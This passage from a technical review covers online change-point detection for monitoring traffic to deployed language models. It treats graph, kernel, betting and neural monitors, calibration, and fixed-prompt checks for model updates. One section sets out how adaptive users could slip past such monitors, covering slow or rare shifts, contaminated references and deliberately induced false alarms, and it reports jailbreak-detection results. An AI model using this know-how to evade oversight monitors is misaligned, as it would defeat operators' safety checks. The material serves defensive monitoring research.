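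In Chen's simulations with 200 observations in 10 dimensions, the test with ordinary shuffling rejected too many unchanged sequences even at an autoregressive coefficient of 0.1. Shuffling in blocks of five corrected this with almost no loss of power. On independent data, the test detected 77.9% of mean shifts with block shuffling and 79.1% with ordinary shuffling, and on autocorrelated data it detected 77.5% with block shuffling. The much greater loss of power in Song's experiment is unsurprising because the dependence was stronger and the sequences were shorter.

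Chen suggests increasing B until one more step lowers the maximum statistic by less than 1%. In single examples with 1,000 observations in 100 dimensions, this rule gave B = 2 for independent data, 6 for a coefficient of 0.1 and 8 for 0.2. Chen also derived a formula for the 5% threshold. With the skewness correction, its results were within 0.08 of the thresholds from 100,000 block permutations, in up to 1,000 dimensions. All of these checks involved weak dependence, and Chen left long-range dependence for later work.

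These results are for the crossing count Z. In *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Change-Point Detection for Multivariate and non-Euclidean Data*, Chu and Chen note that block permutation could also be used with W, S and M.

### From one window to an average run length

Block permutation gives a p-value for one sequence of fixed length. A live monitor tests a new window after every observation, so its ARL also depends on how the statistic changes between windows. The slope g₂ in Chen's online formula describes that change, but its derivation assumes independent observations. The covariance formula for block permutation covers different splits of one sequence, but not a graph that gains and loses observations.

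One way around this is to use the bound described earlier, which requires only a limit on the false-alarm probability at each update and holds however strongly the updates depend on one another. To guarantee an ARL of 10,000, that probability can be at most 1/20,000. Chen checked the block method at 5%, which guarantees an ARL of only 10.5 by the same bound. With L = 200 and blocks of 20, the method cannot reach 1/20,000 at the middle split, because about one rearrangement in 2,500 leaves both groups unchanged. Shorter blocks avoid that limit but preserve less of the dependence.

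Some online methods do allow for dependence:

- *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models* (2024) covers streams in which each observation is a linear function of earlier ones plus noise. The operator sets a target ARL through a parameter α, but actual run lengths may fall short if training data are limited. For embeddings of 768 numbers, even a model that uses only the previous observation has about 590,000 coefficients.
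- *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) covers scores that are independent if they are more than q steps apart. It bounds their sums as if they were independent with q + 1 times the variance. If dependence lasts for 50 requests, the factor is 51. A cumulative-sum rule based on this bound would need a threshold about 51 times as high, so it would be slow to detect changes.
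- *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* includes models in which each observation is a function of past ones plus independent noise. It limits the false discovery rate, not the ARL.

For changes in the mean, *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* suggests raising the threshold according to the total covariance between an observation and all the others. It leaves the proof to future research, along with how to estimate that covariance. None of these methods uses a nearest-neighbour graph, and there appears to be no published ARL formula for Z, W, S or M on dependent streams.

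The dependence itself can change. If users start having longer conversations about the same subjects as before, the distribution of single prompts may stay the same while consecutive prompts become more alike. Song suggests comparing pairs of consecutive observations in such cases, though overlapping pairs are dependent even when the original observations aren't. *CHASM* (2026) describes an online detector designed for changes in dependence, both over time and between variables.

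### Thinning, sessions and residuals

The simplest remedy is to discard most of the data. If the operator keeps a random 1% of requests, it keeps one every 8.6 seconds on average. When a request from a five-request session is kept, there is only a 4% chance that another from that session is kept too. Less than 1% of edges then join requests from the same session, which raises the average Z by about 0.2. The window covers 29 minutes, and an ARL of 10,000 allows one false alarm a day. But the test would probably miss changes that last less than a few minutes, and thinning doesn't remove the effect of daily cycles.

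Using one observation per session keeps more of the data, but sessions can still depend on one another. An agent may open a new session for each call, and thousands of people may ask about the same news story within an hour. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, recommends sampling at session boundaries when traffic is highly autocorrelated, but warns that this does not by itself make the observations exchangeable.

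Another option is to fit a time-series model and run the test on its residuals, the differences between the observations and the model's predictions. *Graph-based Change Point Detection for Functional Data* recommends this for dependent sequences because the residuals of a well-fitting model are approximately exchangeable, but warns that some dependence may remain. In its simulations, the graph tests raised more false alarms under stronger dependence and had less power after adjustment for those false alarms.

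Residuals make a lasting change look smaller. If each observation has a correlation of ρ with the one before, a model that predicts it from the previous one absorbs a fraction ρ of a lasting shift, from the second shifted observation onwards. A shift of Δ standard deviations in the stream becomes a shift of

Δ√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

standard deviations in the residuals. For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.58Δ. This isn't a defect of residuals, because a dependent stream contains less information about its mean than the same number of independent observations.

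A model could predict the embedding of the next prompt from the previous turn of the conversation and the hour of the week. This would be close to Xie's proposal to look for changes in the distribution conditional on the past. The operator would have to fit the model on traffic that contains no change.

### Same-hour references

To allow for a daily or weekly cycle, the operator can compare this Monday's traffic between 9 and 10 with the same hour on earlier Mondays. This is a two-sample test with a fixed division between the groups, so the ARL formulas for a sliding window don't apply.

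A permutation test would have to shuffle whole days, since requests from the same day are affected by the same news and outages. If today is a Monday and we compare it with 20 earlier Mondays, today's value is the largest of the 21 with probability 1/21, assuming nothing has changed and the days are exchangeable. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, just below 5%, and an hourly test that rejects at this level would give about one false alarm a day.

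A less demanding version subtracts the average embedding for each hour of the week and runs the sliding-window test on what is left. With 1,000 batches a day, eight weeks of history give about 330 batches for each of the 168 hours. This removes a cycle in the mean, but the spread of the prompts may also vary during the day, which would affect S and M. Public holidays would still set off alarms.

### Calibrating on real traffic

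Leong's experiments show that a threshold can fail badly when the calibration data don't resemble the traffic. Leong monitored the scores of safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe. The monitor compared the latest scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

Leong built a mixed stream of 3,768 benign prompts from five sources, including general conversations, creative writing and code, to imitate production traffic. For one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

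Here the problem was a mismatch between the calibration data and the traffic, which can occur even if successive prompts are independent. A sliding-window graph test is less prone to this mismatch, because both groups come from recent traffic and the permutation null uses the graph of that same traffic. Varied sources make edges between the groups scarce when their prompts arrive in runs, for example because one customer submits thousands of translation jobs at 2 a.m., but not when the sources are well mixed in time.

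Calibration also needs enough data. For the main experiments, Leong ran the monitor on 50 unchanged streams and set each threshold at the 97th percentile of their maxima. With 50 streams, that percentile depends almost entirely on the two or three highest values. The false-alarm rates for the four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, although the percentile implies a target of 3%. Leong did not test whether noise in the thresholds caused this spread.

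For a graph test, the operator could replay stored traffic in its original order and count the alarms. This keeps every kind of dependence, including cycles. Estimating an ARL of 10,000 to within about 10% takes around a million observations, which is one day of requests but nearly three years of batches. But a single day contains only one daily cycle, and the traffic will change over three years. An undetected fault in the stored traffic would also produce extra alarms. If the operator raised the threshold to remove them, the monitor would be less likely to detect the fault if it recurred.

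As a compromise, the operator could give every stored session a random new start time while keeping the gaps between its requests, though this does not seem to have been tested. The new stream has no cycles and no lasting change, but it keeps the dependence within sessions. The operator can generate as many such streams as needed and choose the threshold that gives the target ARL. If the monitor raises many more alarms on the original stream, the excess must come from cycles, links between sessions or real changes.

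## Do they hold when users adapt to avoid detection?

Some users of a language-model service have reason to avoid detection, for instance if they are trying to get around its safety rules. The average run length (ARL) does not show whether a monitor will detect them, because it measures the average time to a false alarm when nothing in the stream changes. For example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an infinite ARL but would detect nothing.

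Published detection delays for nearest-neighbour tests offer little assurance against users who adapt, because they come from simulations in which researchers chose the new distribution in advance and nobody reacted to the monitor. The usual delay guarantees also assume a fixed post-change distribution. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove that these guarantees can fail when an adversary tunes the change to the false-alarm constraint.

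Adaptation can also weaken the ARL guarantee. When users rephrase a request each time the service refuses it, their prompts depend on earlier ones. This adds to the traffic's autocorrelation even if these users make up a constant share of it, so false alarms may come more often than the operator intended.

### Small shifts, contaminated references and induced alarms

Hostile traffic is hard to detect when it is rare or grows slowly. The shortage of crossing edges is proportional to the square of the affected share of traffic, and a short window covers only a small part of a gradual change.

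The reference may also contain hostile traffic, because a sliding window uses its older observations as the reference and nobody checks them. If hostile requests overlap with ordinary ones and their share of the older group is half their share of the newer group, the signal is only about a quarter of what it would be with a clean older group. Once the window has refilled, both groups have the same share of hostile requests and the signal disappears.

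The opposite problem is an alarm set off by harmless prompts, sometimes on purpose. Thousands of accounts might start sending the same harmless puzzle, either because it is popular or to distract the service's staff. The mix of prompts has changed, so the alarm is a true detection, and the ARL does not limit how often such alarms occur, but the alarm is useless to a team looking for harm. If the team raises the threshold to reduce these alarms, it will detect real attacks later. If it ignores alarms for a while after each one, as Chen did for five days in the phone-call study, a harmful change could begin and fill the window during that time.

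Hostile data can make a detector both report change-points that do not exist and miss real ones. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) gives an example in which contamination did this to a leading robust offline detector.

### Robust change detection

Minimax-robust methods seek the shortest worst-case delay when the operator does not know the exact distributions. In *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009) have the operator specify one class of possible distributions for before the change and another for after it. Of all the rules that meet the ARL target for every distribution in the first class, theirs has the smallest worst-case delay.

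For suitable classes of distributions, the solution is a cumulative-sum rule designed for the least favourable pair, roughly the two that are hardest to tell apart. The rule adds up each observation's log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the post-change distribution fits it than the pre-change one, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative.

In one example, the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the mean rises from 0 to 1, and up to 5% of observations may come from any distribution. By the paper's equations, the robust rule limits each log likelihood ratio to between about −0.95 and 0.95. A threshold of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. The total therefore takes at least eight observations to rise from zero to the threshold, however extreme they are.

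This protection slows detection even when nobody is attacking. With an ARL of 1,000 and no contamination, the robust rule took 15.1 observations to detect the change, compared with about 10.5 for the best rule for clean data. A rule that allowed for only 0.5% contamination took 11.3. (One of the paper's tables gives 9.1 for the clean-data rule, but two others give about 10.5.)

According to *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021), the robust rule remains optimal even if the distributions vary over time within their classes. That helps against users who keep changing their behaviour. But the observations must be independent, and the operator must know the classes, which is unrealistic for embeddings. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) allows a more flexible class of post-change distributions, but assumes the operator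 knows the pre-change distribution exactly.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, need less information about ordinary data. In their model, each observation comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability at most ε, and that distribution can differ from one observation to the next. They prove that some changes are then undetectable. If ordinary observations can have any distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ, no rule can reliably detect every shift in the mean of size

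σ√(ε/2)

or less, because contamination can hide it. This is 0.07σ when ε is 1% and 0.16σ when ε is 5%. Waiting longer doesn't help.

For larger shifts in one dimension, their own rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm if ε is below 9%. It detects moderate shifts after a number of observations proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the size of the shift. In many dimensions, the theory requires independent coordinates, a limit on ε of 8% or 4% depending on how heavy the tails are, and a rough idea of κ. When contamination is the main obstacle, the smallest shift the theory covers grows like the square root of the dimension, so it is 28 times as large in 768 dimensions as in one. Part of this growth comes from the method of proof, since an earlier bound for normal data grows more slowly.

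Both approaches assume that hostile observations do not depend on what other users send. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) distinguishes this from a stronger attack in which the adversary sees the whole sample before altering part of it. Users cannot normally see one another's prompts, so the weaker attack may be the right one to assume for a language-model service. But they can see how the service responds to their own prompts and adjust the next one.

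### Could a graph test tolerate contamination?

A permutation test can allow for a fixed share of corrupted data by raising its threshold. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes a kernel test by Schrab and Kim that does this. If at most a share ε₀ of the sample is corrupt, the test adds 2ε₀ times the largest possible value of its statistic to the usual permutation threshold. Even users who deliberately flood the system cannot cause extra false alarms unless their inputs exceed that share of the sample. The higher threshold also makes the test miss real changes of a similar size.

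The same approach would work badly with an ordinary nearest-neighbour graph. In a window of 200 requests with k = 5, replacing one request can alter up to 204 of the 1,000 edges: its own five and one from each of the other 199 requests. If requests have two mutual neighbours on average, 204 edges equal about 11 standard deviations of the crossing count at the middle split. The threshold for Z is only about 4, so allowing for the worst that even one corrupt request could do would make the test useless.

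A limit on in-degree would reduce this allowance. *A new robust graph for graph-based methods* (Zhu and Chen, 2023) proposes the hub-resistant graph described earlier, and *A Robust Framework for Graph-based Two-Sample Tests Using Weights* (2023) reduces the influence of hubs by weighting edges. But "robust" in these titles means resistant to hubs, and neither paper offers a guarantee against hostile users.

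The operator can also change what goes into the monitor and what happens after an alarm. No one appears to have published tests of the following measures with nearest-neighbour graphs, so their benefits for such a monitor are inferences.

### An audited reference and several windows

Keeping a fixed reference sample alongside the sliding window, as suggested earlier, would let slow changes add up. Staff should first check for hostile traffic in the period the sample comes from. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen requests and find none that are hostile, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of that period's traffic was hostile. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 requests.

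Random checks give little information about which requests to remove. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied this problem for tests that flag single items as unusual compared with a reference sample, and found that contamination usually makes such tests too cautious. For example, if 50 of 1,000 reference requests are hostile and have the highest unusualness scores, a test with a 2% false-alarm limit flags a new request only if it scores higher than at least 31 of those 50.

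Deleting the most unusual items without checking them causes the opposite error, more false alarms, because some of those items are legitimate and other legitimate requests look stranger without them. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label a small number of the highest-scoring items, such as 50, and delete only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this improved detection without raising the false-alarm rate above its target. This method depends on hostile items having high scores. If an adversary plants items that look more ordinary than real traffic, contamination can increase false alarms instead.

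Each time the operator replaces an outdated reference, the new one needs its own audit. The operator would also have to calibrate the threshold without the sliding-window ARL formulas. Song describes a precedent that uses a different statistic, a kernel method by Wei and Xie. It compares recent windows with a historical sample and has approximations for its ARL and detection delay.

Running several sliding windows of different lengths is a simpler way to look for slow changes, since a window ten times as long covers ten times as much of a steady drift. But false alarms from the monitors add up, so with three windows, each monitor needs an ARL about three times the overall target, and therefore a slightly higher threshold.

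### Limits on each account

The operator can limit how many observations each account contributes to the window. With a limit of two in a window of 200, no account can supply more than 1% of the data, so it is harder for one user to cause an alarm or contaminate the reference. A limit of one would also remove the dependence between requests in the same session.

If the program enforces the limit by keeping only the latest request from each account, frequent users will almost always appear in the newer part of the window, and the two groups will differ even when nothing has changed. The program can largely avoid this bias by keeping an account's first request and ignoring later ones until the first has left the window.

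A limit makes it harder to detect misuse by a single account, or a fault that affects one large customer, because each account now provides at most 1% of the observations. A limit also does little against someone with many accounts, unless the operator applies it to something harder to create in large numbers, such as the organisation that pays.

Another option is to divide the accounts into groups, monitor each group separately and raise an alarm only when several groups show a change. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) analyses this problem for sensors, where an adversary controls at most M of them. The adversary knows when the change occurs and sees all the honest sensors' data. The paper defines the ARL as the shortest expected time to a false alarm that any adversary could cause, so its guarantee covers induced alarms.

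One of their rules waits until M + 1 sensors have each raised an alarm, so that at least one alarm comes from a sensor that attackers don't control. For example, an operator might divide its accounts into 20 groups and assume that hostile users control at most three, so the rule waits for four alarms. In the worst case, the three hostile groups raise alarms immediately, and the first false alarm from any of the other 17 triggers the rule. If run lengths are exponential, each group needs an ARL of 170,000 to give the whole system an ARL of 10,000.

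The rule can detect a change reliably only if the change affects more than M honest groups. It therefore suits changes in the model or in the whole population of users, and could miss an attack from a few accounts. Fellouris and colleagues also propose leaving out the M sensors with the most evidence of a change and adding up the evidence from the rest. If the change affected all 17 honest groups, this method would detect it about 14 times as fast when false alarms are very rare. But it requires known distributions before and after the change, whereas counting alarms requires only a reliable ARL for each group.

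### Reviewing individual requests as well

A filter that judges each request separately can catch a single harmful prompt, which a test on 200 requests would almost certainly miss. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combined such filters with a monitor for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to make a model give harmful responses it would normally refuse).

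The monitor keeps a fixed reference sample for each known attack method. It uses the model's internal representations of the prompts to measure how unusual the last ten are, on average, compared with each sample. It raises an alarm if they match even the closest sample poorly three times in a row. A second version accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

In streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to a new attack method halfway through, the ten-prompt version detected 46% of the switches and the full-history version detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method. When Qian and colleagues restricted the full-history version to ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 38%, which supports keeping a longer history alongside a short window.

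They then replayed stored streams through two existing filters, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. The table gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that each system intercepted, assuming that sending a prompt for stricter review prevents the harm.

| Filter | Alone | With the ten-prompt monitor | With the full-history monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

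The monitors sent an extra 8% to 16% of prompts for review, and every 100 extra reviews intercepted only five to eight more attacks. The streams contained only attack prompts, so that number would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. After an alarm, the system also reviews every later prompt in the stream, which might be practical for one account but not for a million requests a day. The simulated attackers did not react to the monitor.

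The monitor uses several reference samples, which suggests a way to deal with repeated harmless alarms. It is designed to ignore a switch between known attack methods, and it raised alarms in less than 1% of streams that contained such a switch. Similarly, once reviewers had checked a sample of the harmless puzzle, an operator could add it to the references so that the next wave would not need another review. However, each added sample could also let hostile traffic that resembles it escape detection. Across the eleven attack methods that Qian and colleagues tested, the detection rate rose with a new method's distance from the closest known one (correlation 0.98).

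## How do other monitors of deployed models compare?

Like the nearest-neighbour test, some other monitors test for any change in a stream of embeddings, and some of these learn what to test for while they run. Others are designed to be narrower, checking only whether the model still responds to a fixed prompt in the same way, or only whether its answers have got worse.

### Betting that something has changed

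A nearest-neighbour test isn't designed to detect change in one particular direction. A test that is can be very sensitive to change in that direction but nearly useless for other changes. Song simulated 500 sequences of 120 observations in which the means of all 200 coordinates rose slightly halfway through. A scan of only the sum of the coordinates detected 443 of the changes. When half of the means fell by the same amount instead of rising, the scan detected 34, not many more than the 25 false alarms expected at the 5% level.

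Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a monitor that learns from the stream where to aim and still limits false alarms. It is based on the e-detector, the running measure of evidence introduced earlier, which they explain as a betting game. Each round has three steps:

1. Using only past data, the program chooses a witness function f, a score between 0 and 1 that should be higher after the change than before it.
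2. The next observation X arrives. The return r is its score minus the average score before any change, f(X) − E[f(X)].
3. The program multiplies its money by 1 + λr, where λ is the fraction it stakes.

If nothing has changed, the return averages zero for any f, because the program chose f before seeing X, so no strategy can make money on average. After a change, a good witness function gives positive returns and the money grows exponentially.

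A bet that started long before the change may have lost most of its money by the time the change comes. The program therefore puts in one new unit at every step, which makes the total

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), with M₀ = 0.

By time t the program has put in t units. If nothing has changed, the bets add nothing on average, so the expected total when the alarm goes off is at most the expected time of the alarm. With a threshold of 1/α, that total is at least 1/α, so the expected time of the alarm, called the average run length (ARL), is also at least 1/α.

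An operator who wants an ARL of at least 10,000 sets the threshold to 10,000. This requires no approximation of a tail probability, so the operator can choose a target of 30 million without relying on a formula that has only been checked for much smaller targets.

Suppose scores average 0.5 before a change, every score after it is 0.8, and λ = 0.5. Each return after the change is then 0.3, and the total grows by 15% a step. The total takes 52 observations to rise from zero to 10,000, and 109 to reach 30 million.

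The fixed stake limits how fast the monitor can react. Even if the score jumps from 0 to 1, the total grows by only 50% a step and needs 21 observations to get from zero to 10,000. In the earlier example with k = 1, perfect separation pushed Z past its threshold after four observations. The total is usually above zero when a change comes, which shortens the wait. A larger stake would shorten it further but increase the losses on bad bets.

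E-detectors are also easy to combine, because the average of several is itself an e-detector and keeps the same threshold. When several nearest-neighbour monitors run together, their false alarms add up, so each needs a higher threshold. Averaging can delay detection, though. If only one of two e-detectors responds to a change, it has to reach twice the threshold, which takes about five more observations if it grows by 15% per observation.

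### What a small calibration set can guarantee

The operator does not know the average score before the change, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with the average over a calibration set of m observations from a period without a change. They prove that the ARL is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows. The proof requires the calibration set to be independent of the stream and not to be used in choosing the witness function. The witness functions must also come from a class simple enough that a large calibration set gives good estimates of all their averages at once. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an operator can't use it to decide how large m should be.

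Zhou and colleagues relied on simulation to check whether the average run length (ARL) met its target. For each setting, they ran 2,000 streams without a change, with m between 10 and 1,000. One version used a fixed score, and the other kept refitting a classifier to five-dimensional normal data. The measured ARL was above its target in nearly every setting. The main exception was m = 10 with a target of 10,000. They used m = 30 in the rest of their experiments.

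These figures are averages over many calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. In the fixed-score simulation, the average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.04, and about one set in six gives an average that is too low by at least that much. Returns then average at least 0.04 when nothing has changed. With λ = 0.5, this adds 2% to the total at each step, and by a rough calculation the total reaches 10,000 after a few hundred observations. Other sets give an average that is too high and produce very long runs. These raise the overall average, which would explain why the measured ARL for fixed scores was far above the target.

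The problem should be smaller when the program keeps refitting the witness function, since the function's errors then vary in direction. It also shrinks as m grows. A hospital that has just installed a new system may have only 30 examples, but a service with a million requests a day could use 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues assume that observations are independent over time. The betting argument requires only a weaker condition, that the return averages zero or less given everything that came before. But a calibration set estimates the average score over all traffic, not the average given the last few requests. If an automated agent sends twenty similar prompts in a row, a classifier trained on the first ten will give the next ten high scores, and the program will make money on its bets although nothing has changed. Autocorrelation therefore threatens this guarantee in much the same way as it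 does the nearest-neighbour one.

### Restaurant reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested several adaptive monitors. One fits a classifier to embeddings. Another uses GPT-4.1 mini to read past observations and propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to have shifted, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. Its classifier uses the answers instead of embeddings. A combined monitor averages the two.

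The nearest-neighbour tests were compared with fixed monitors, which scored each observation by its distance from the centre of the calibration data or by its similarity to a direction chosen in advance. The table gives the order in which the methods detected each change.

| Stream | Change | Fastest adaptive monitors | Fixed monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rose from 52% to 88% | Questions, then combined | Slower |
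| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Combined, then questions | One roughly level with the embedding monitor |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Combined, then questions | Much slower |
| Clinical notes | Update to an AI scribe | Combined and embedding | Much slower |

For the reviews, one fixed monitor was designed in advance for the correct change. It used the direction from the embedding of a sentence describing a typical review to the embedding of one describing a review about atmosphere. It was still slow to detect the change, so describing a change in words does not reliably give the direction in which embeddings will move. A fixed monitor that used the true difference between the average embeddings was only slightly faster than the one based on questions.

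The test on clinical notes comes closest to monitoring a deployed language model. An AI scribe drafts notes of patients' visits, and clinicians correct them. Each observation was the set of edits a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco made to one draft. The vendor updated the model in February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. The monitor's learned questions indicated that edits removing or restructuring unneeded content became less common after the update. Rheumatologists also reported better-structured notes with less unnecessary information.

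The product update was real, but the streams were partly artificial. Zhou and colleagues drew notes at random from the 60 days before the update and the 60 days after it, which removes most autocorrelation and any gradual drift. They measured false alarms on the reviews and photographs but not on the clinical notes. The streams were short, with at most 350 observations, and the thresholds included values around 300. At a million requests a day, an ARL of 300 requests would allow a false alarm every 26 seconds.

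The questions also incur model fees, with a median of $2.26 to monitor one stream of reviews. At that rate, applying the method to every request of a large service would cost at least $6,000 a day, so an operator would have to monitor only a sample of requests.

### Kernel and neural-network CUSUM

A kernel method uses all the distances between observations and not just the shortest. It measures similarity with a function k(x, y) that falls as x and y move apart, such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)), where h sets the scale. It then compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups:

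MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

Here X and X′ are independent older observations, and Y and Y′ are independent newer ones. For kernels like this one, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The energy scan that Song used is equivalent to a kernel scan, because each energy distance equals twice the MMD² of a matching kernel.

Song compared the energy scan with graph scans on the same simulated data, offline. On the 500 sequences for which the crossing count misplaced the change, the energy scan detected 487 changes and was typically off by two observations, slightly worse than the statistic S on the nearest-neighbour graph. When the mean shifted in one of 200 coordinates, the energy scan detected 16% of changes, while a scan that took the largest shift in any coordinate detected 67%. Unchanged coordinates therefore dilute the shift in kernel scans, as they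 do in graph scans.

These offline results can't tell us whether Wei and Xie's online kernel method, mentioned earlier, would raise an alarm sooner than a nearest-neighbour monitor.

Neural-network CUSUM replaces the kernel with a learned function. The classical cumulative-sum rule requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (Gong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a small network to distinguish recent observations from a reference sample. With enough data and a suitable training loss, the network's best possible output is the log of the ratio between the two densities, which is what the classical rule adds up.

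The program trains the network on part of the recent window and tests it on the rest. It then updates the total S:

S_t = max(S_{t−1} + ḡ(recent) − ḡ(reference) − c, 0),

where ḡ is the average output over the test data. The small constant c makes the total drift downwards when nothing has changed. Testing on separate data matters because a network can always find some difference between the observations it was trained on.

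Gong and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the ARL to future work and set the threshold by simulation. The exponential approximation described earlier lets them estimate a long ARL from short sequences. In their simulations, the logarithm of the ARL grew roughly in proportion to the threshold.

One comparison covered ten kinds of change in 100 dimensions, with every method set to the same average run length. The neural rule detected nine of them faster than any other practical method. For a small shift in a few means, it took 1,520 observations on average, compared with 2,117 for the next best method and 359 for a rule that was given both distributions. It was slower only for a change in covariance, which it detected after 1,218 observations, compared with 921 for a window-based version of the classical rule.

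The neural rule also did well on measurements from a neutrino experiment. When each method had a 2% chance of a false alarm before the change, the neural rule missed 30% of changes and the other six methods missed 88% to 100%. None of the tests involved text.

### Sending the same prompt every hour

All of these methods respond to changes in users' prompts as well as to changes in the model. An operator or customer who wants to detect only changes in the model can send it the same prompt every time.

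In the study described at the start, Chauvin and colleagues did this by sending only the letter "x" as the prompt and requesting one token in reply. The probabilities for that token vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because other requests on the same server and differences between machines affect the arithmetic. Averaging over repeated replies removes most of this noise.

In controlled tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Using it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, versus $146 for a method that compares longer responses and $332 for one that repeats 100 algebra questions.

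On live services, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 hourly replies with the previous day's. They reported a change if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They give no ARL for this rule, but their results allow a rough lower estimate. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hours. If all 37 were false alarms, the ARL would be about 10,000 hourly tests. The true ARL is probably higher, though no provider they contacted confirmed a change.

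The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes a version that needs only the reply. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero and looks for prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, so small numerical variations determine which one appears. A slight change to the model widens the gap between them, and one stops appearing.

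A single check of this kind is unreliable because, if two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all show the same one a quarter of the time. The live trial therefore averaged over five prompts and counted a change only if the difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. It found eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

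In the first weeks of the routing bug described earlier, neither method would have reliably caught it. If a bug sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers at random, a prompt sent every hour will reach those servers only about once every five days. A fixed prompt can also miss a change that affects only later parts of a response or only certain subjects. But fixed prompts help explain other alarms. If the response embeddings shift while replies to fixed prompts stay the same, a change in the traffic becomes the more likely cause.

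### Looking only for harm

A monitor of performance can ignore the students who arrive in September unless the model serves them badly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does this with a small number of human labels. A second model judges many responses, and people label a few. The estimate of the average loss, such as the share of wrong answers, is

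average judged loss on unlabelled responses + average (true loss − judged loss) on labelled ones.

The second term corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. A better judge makes the estimate less noisy.

The method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average loss since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter guarantee than one on the average run length (ARL). It allows the inputs to change in any way, as long as the average loss stays within the tolerance.

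In one test, a language model with 2 billion parameters answered questions that became harder from step 200. Each step had one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the labels, and at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Averaging over the whole period makes the monitor slower to detect a change the longer it runs. Suppose a model gives 10% wrong answers for 10,000 steps, the rate then jumps to 30%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The overall average takes another 3,333 steps to pass the 15% limit, even if every wrong answer is identified. An operator could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

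In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible models instead of one. For each batch of new inputs, they sample versions of the classifier and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main one. They flag the batch if that rate is above the 90th percentile of rates on held-out original data. The idea is that plausible models disagree most where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

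The method flagged 99% of 50-image batches of tissue scans from a new hospital, where the classifier was known to do worse. On hospital records, it raised few alarms over several years in which a mortality predictor's accuracy barely fell. It also flagged the shift when Nguyen and colleagues applied a predictor trained on younger adults to older patients.

They prove, under assumptions about the shift, that the method flags harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. Those assumptions matter because the disagreement rate depends only on the inputs and the model, so the method can't detect a fall in accuracy when neither changes, as in the earlier tax example. Its 10% limit on false alarms applies to each batch separately, so an operator who tests many batches should expect some false alarms.

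### The methods side by side

None of these experiments ran a live nearest-neighbour monitor alongside a betting, kernel or neural one. Zhou and colleagues compared their monitors only with fixed scores, and none of the seven methods that Gong and colleagues compared was a graph test. Chu and Chen reported delays of 23 to 50 observations, and Gong and colleagues reported much longer ones, but they simulated different changes, so the delays do not show which method is faster.

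| Method | What it monitors | Data needed in advance | Limit on false alarms | Dependence over time | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
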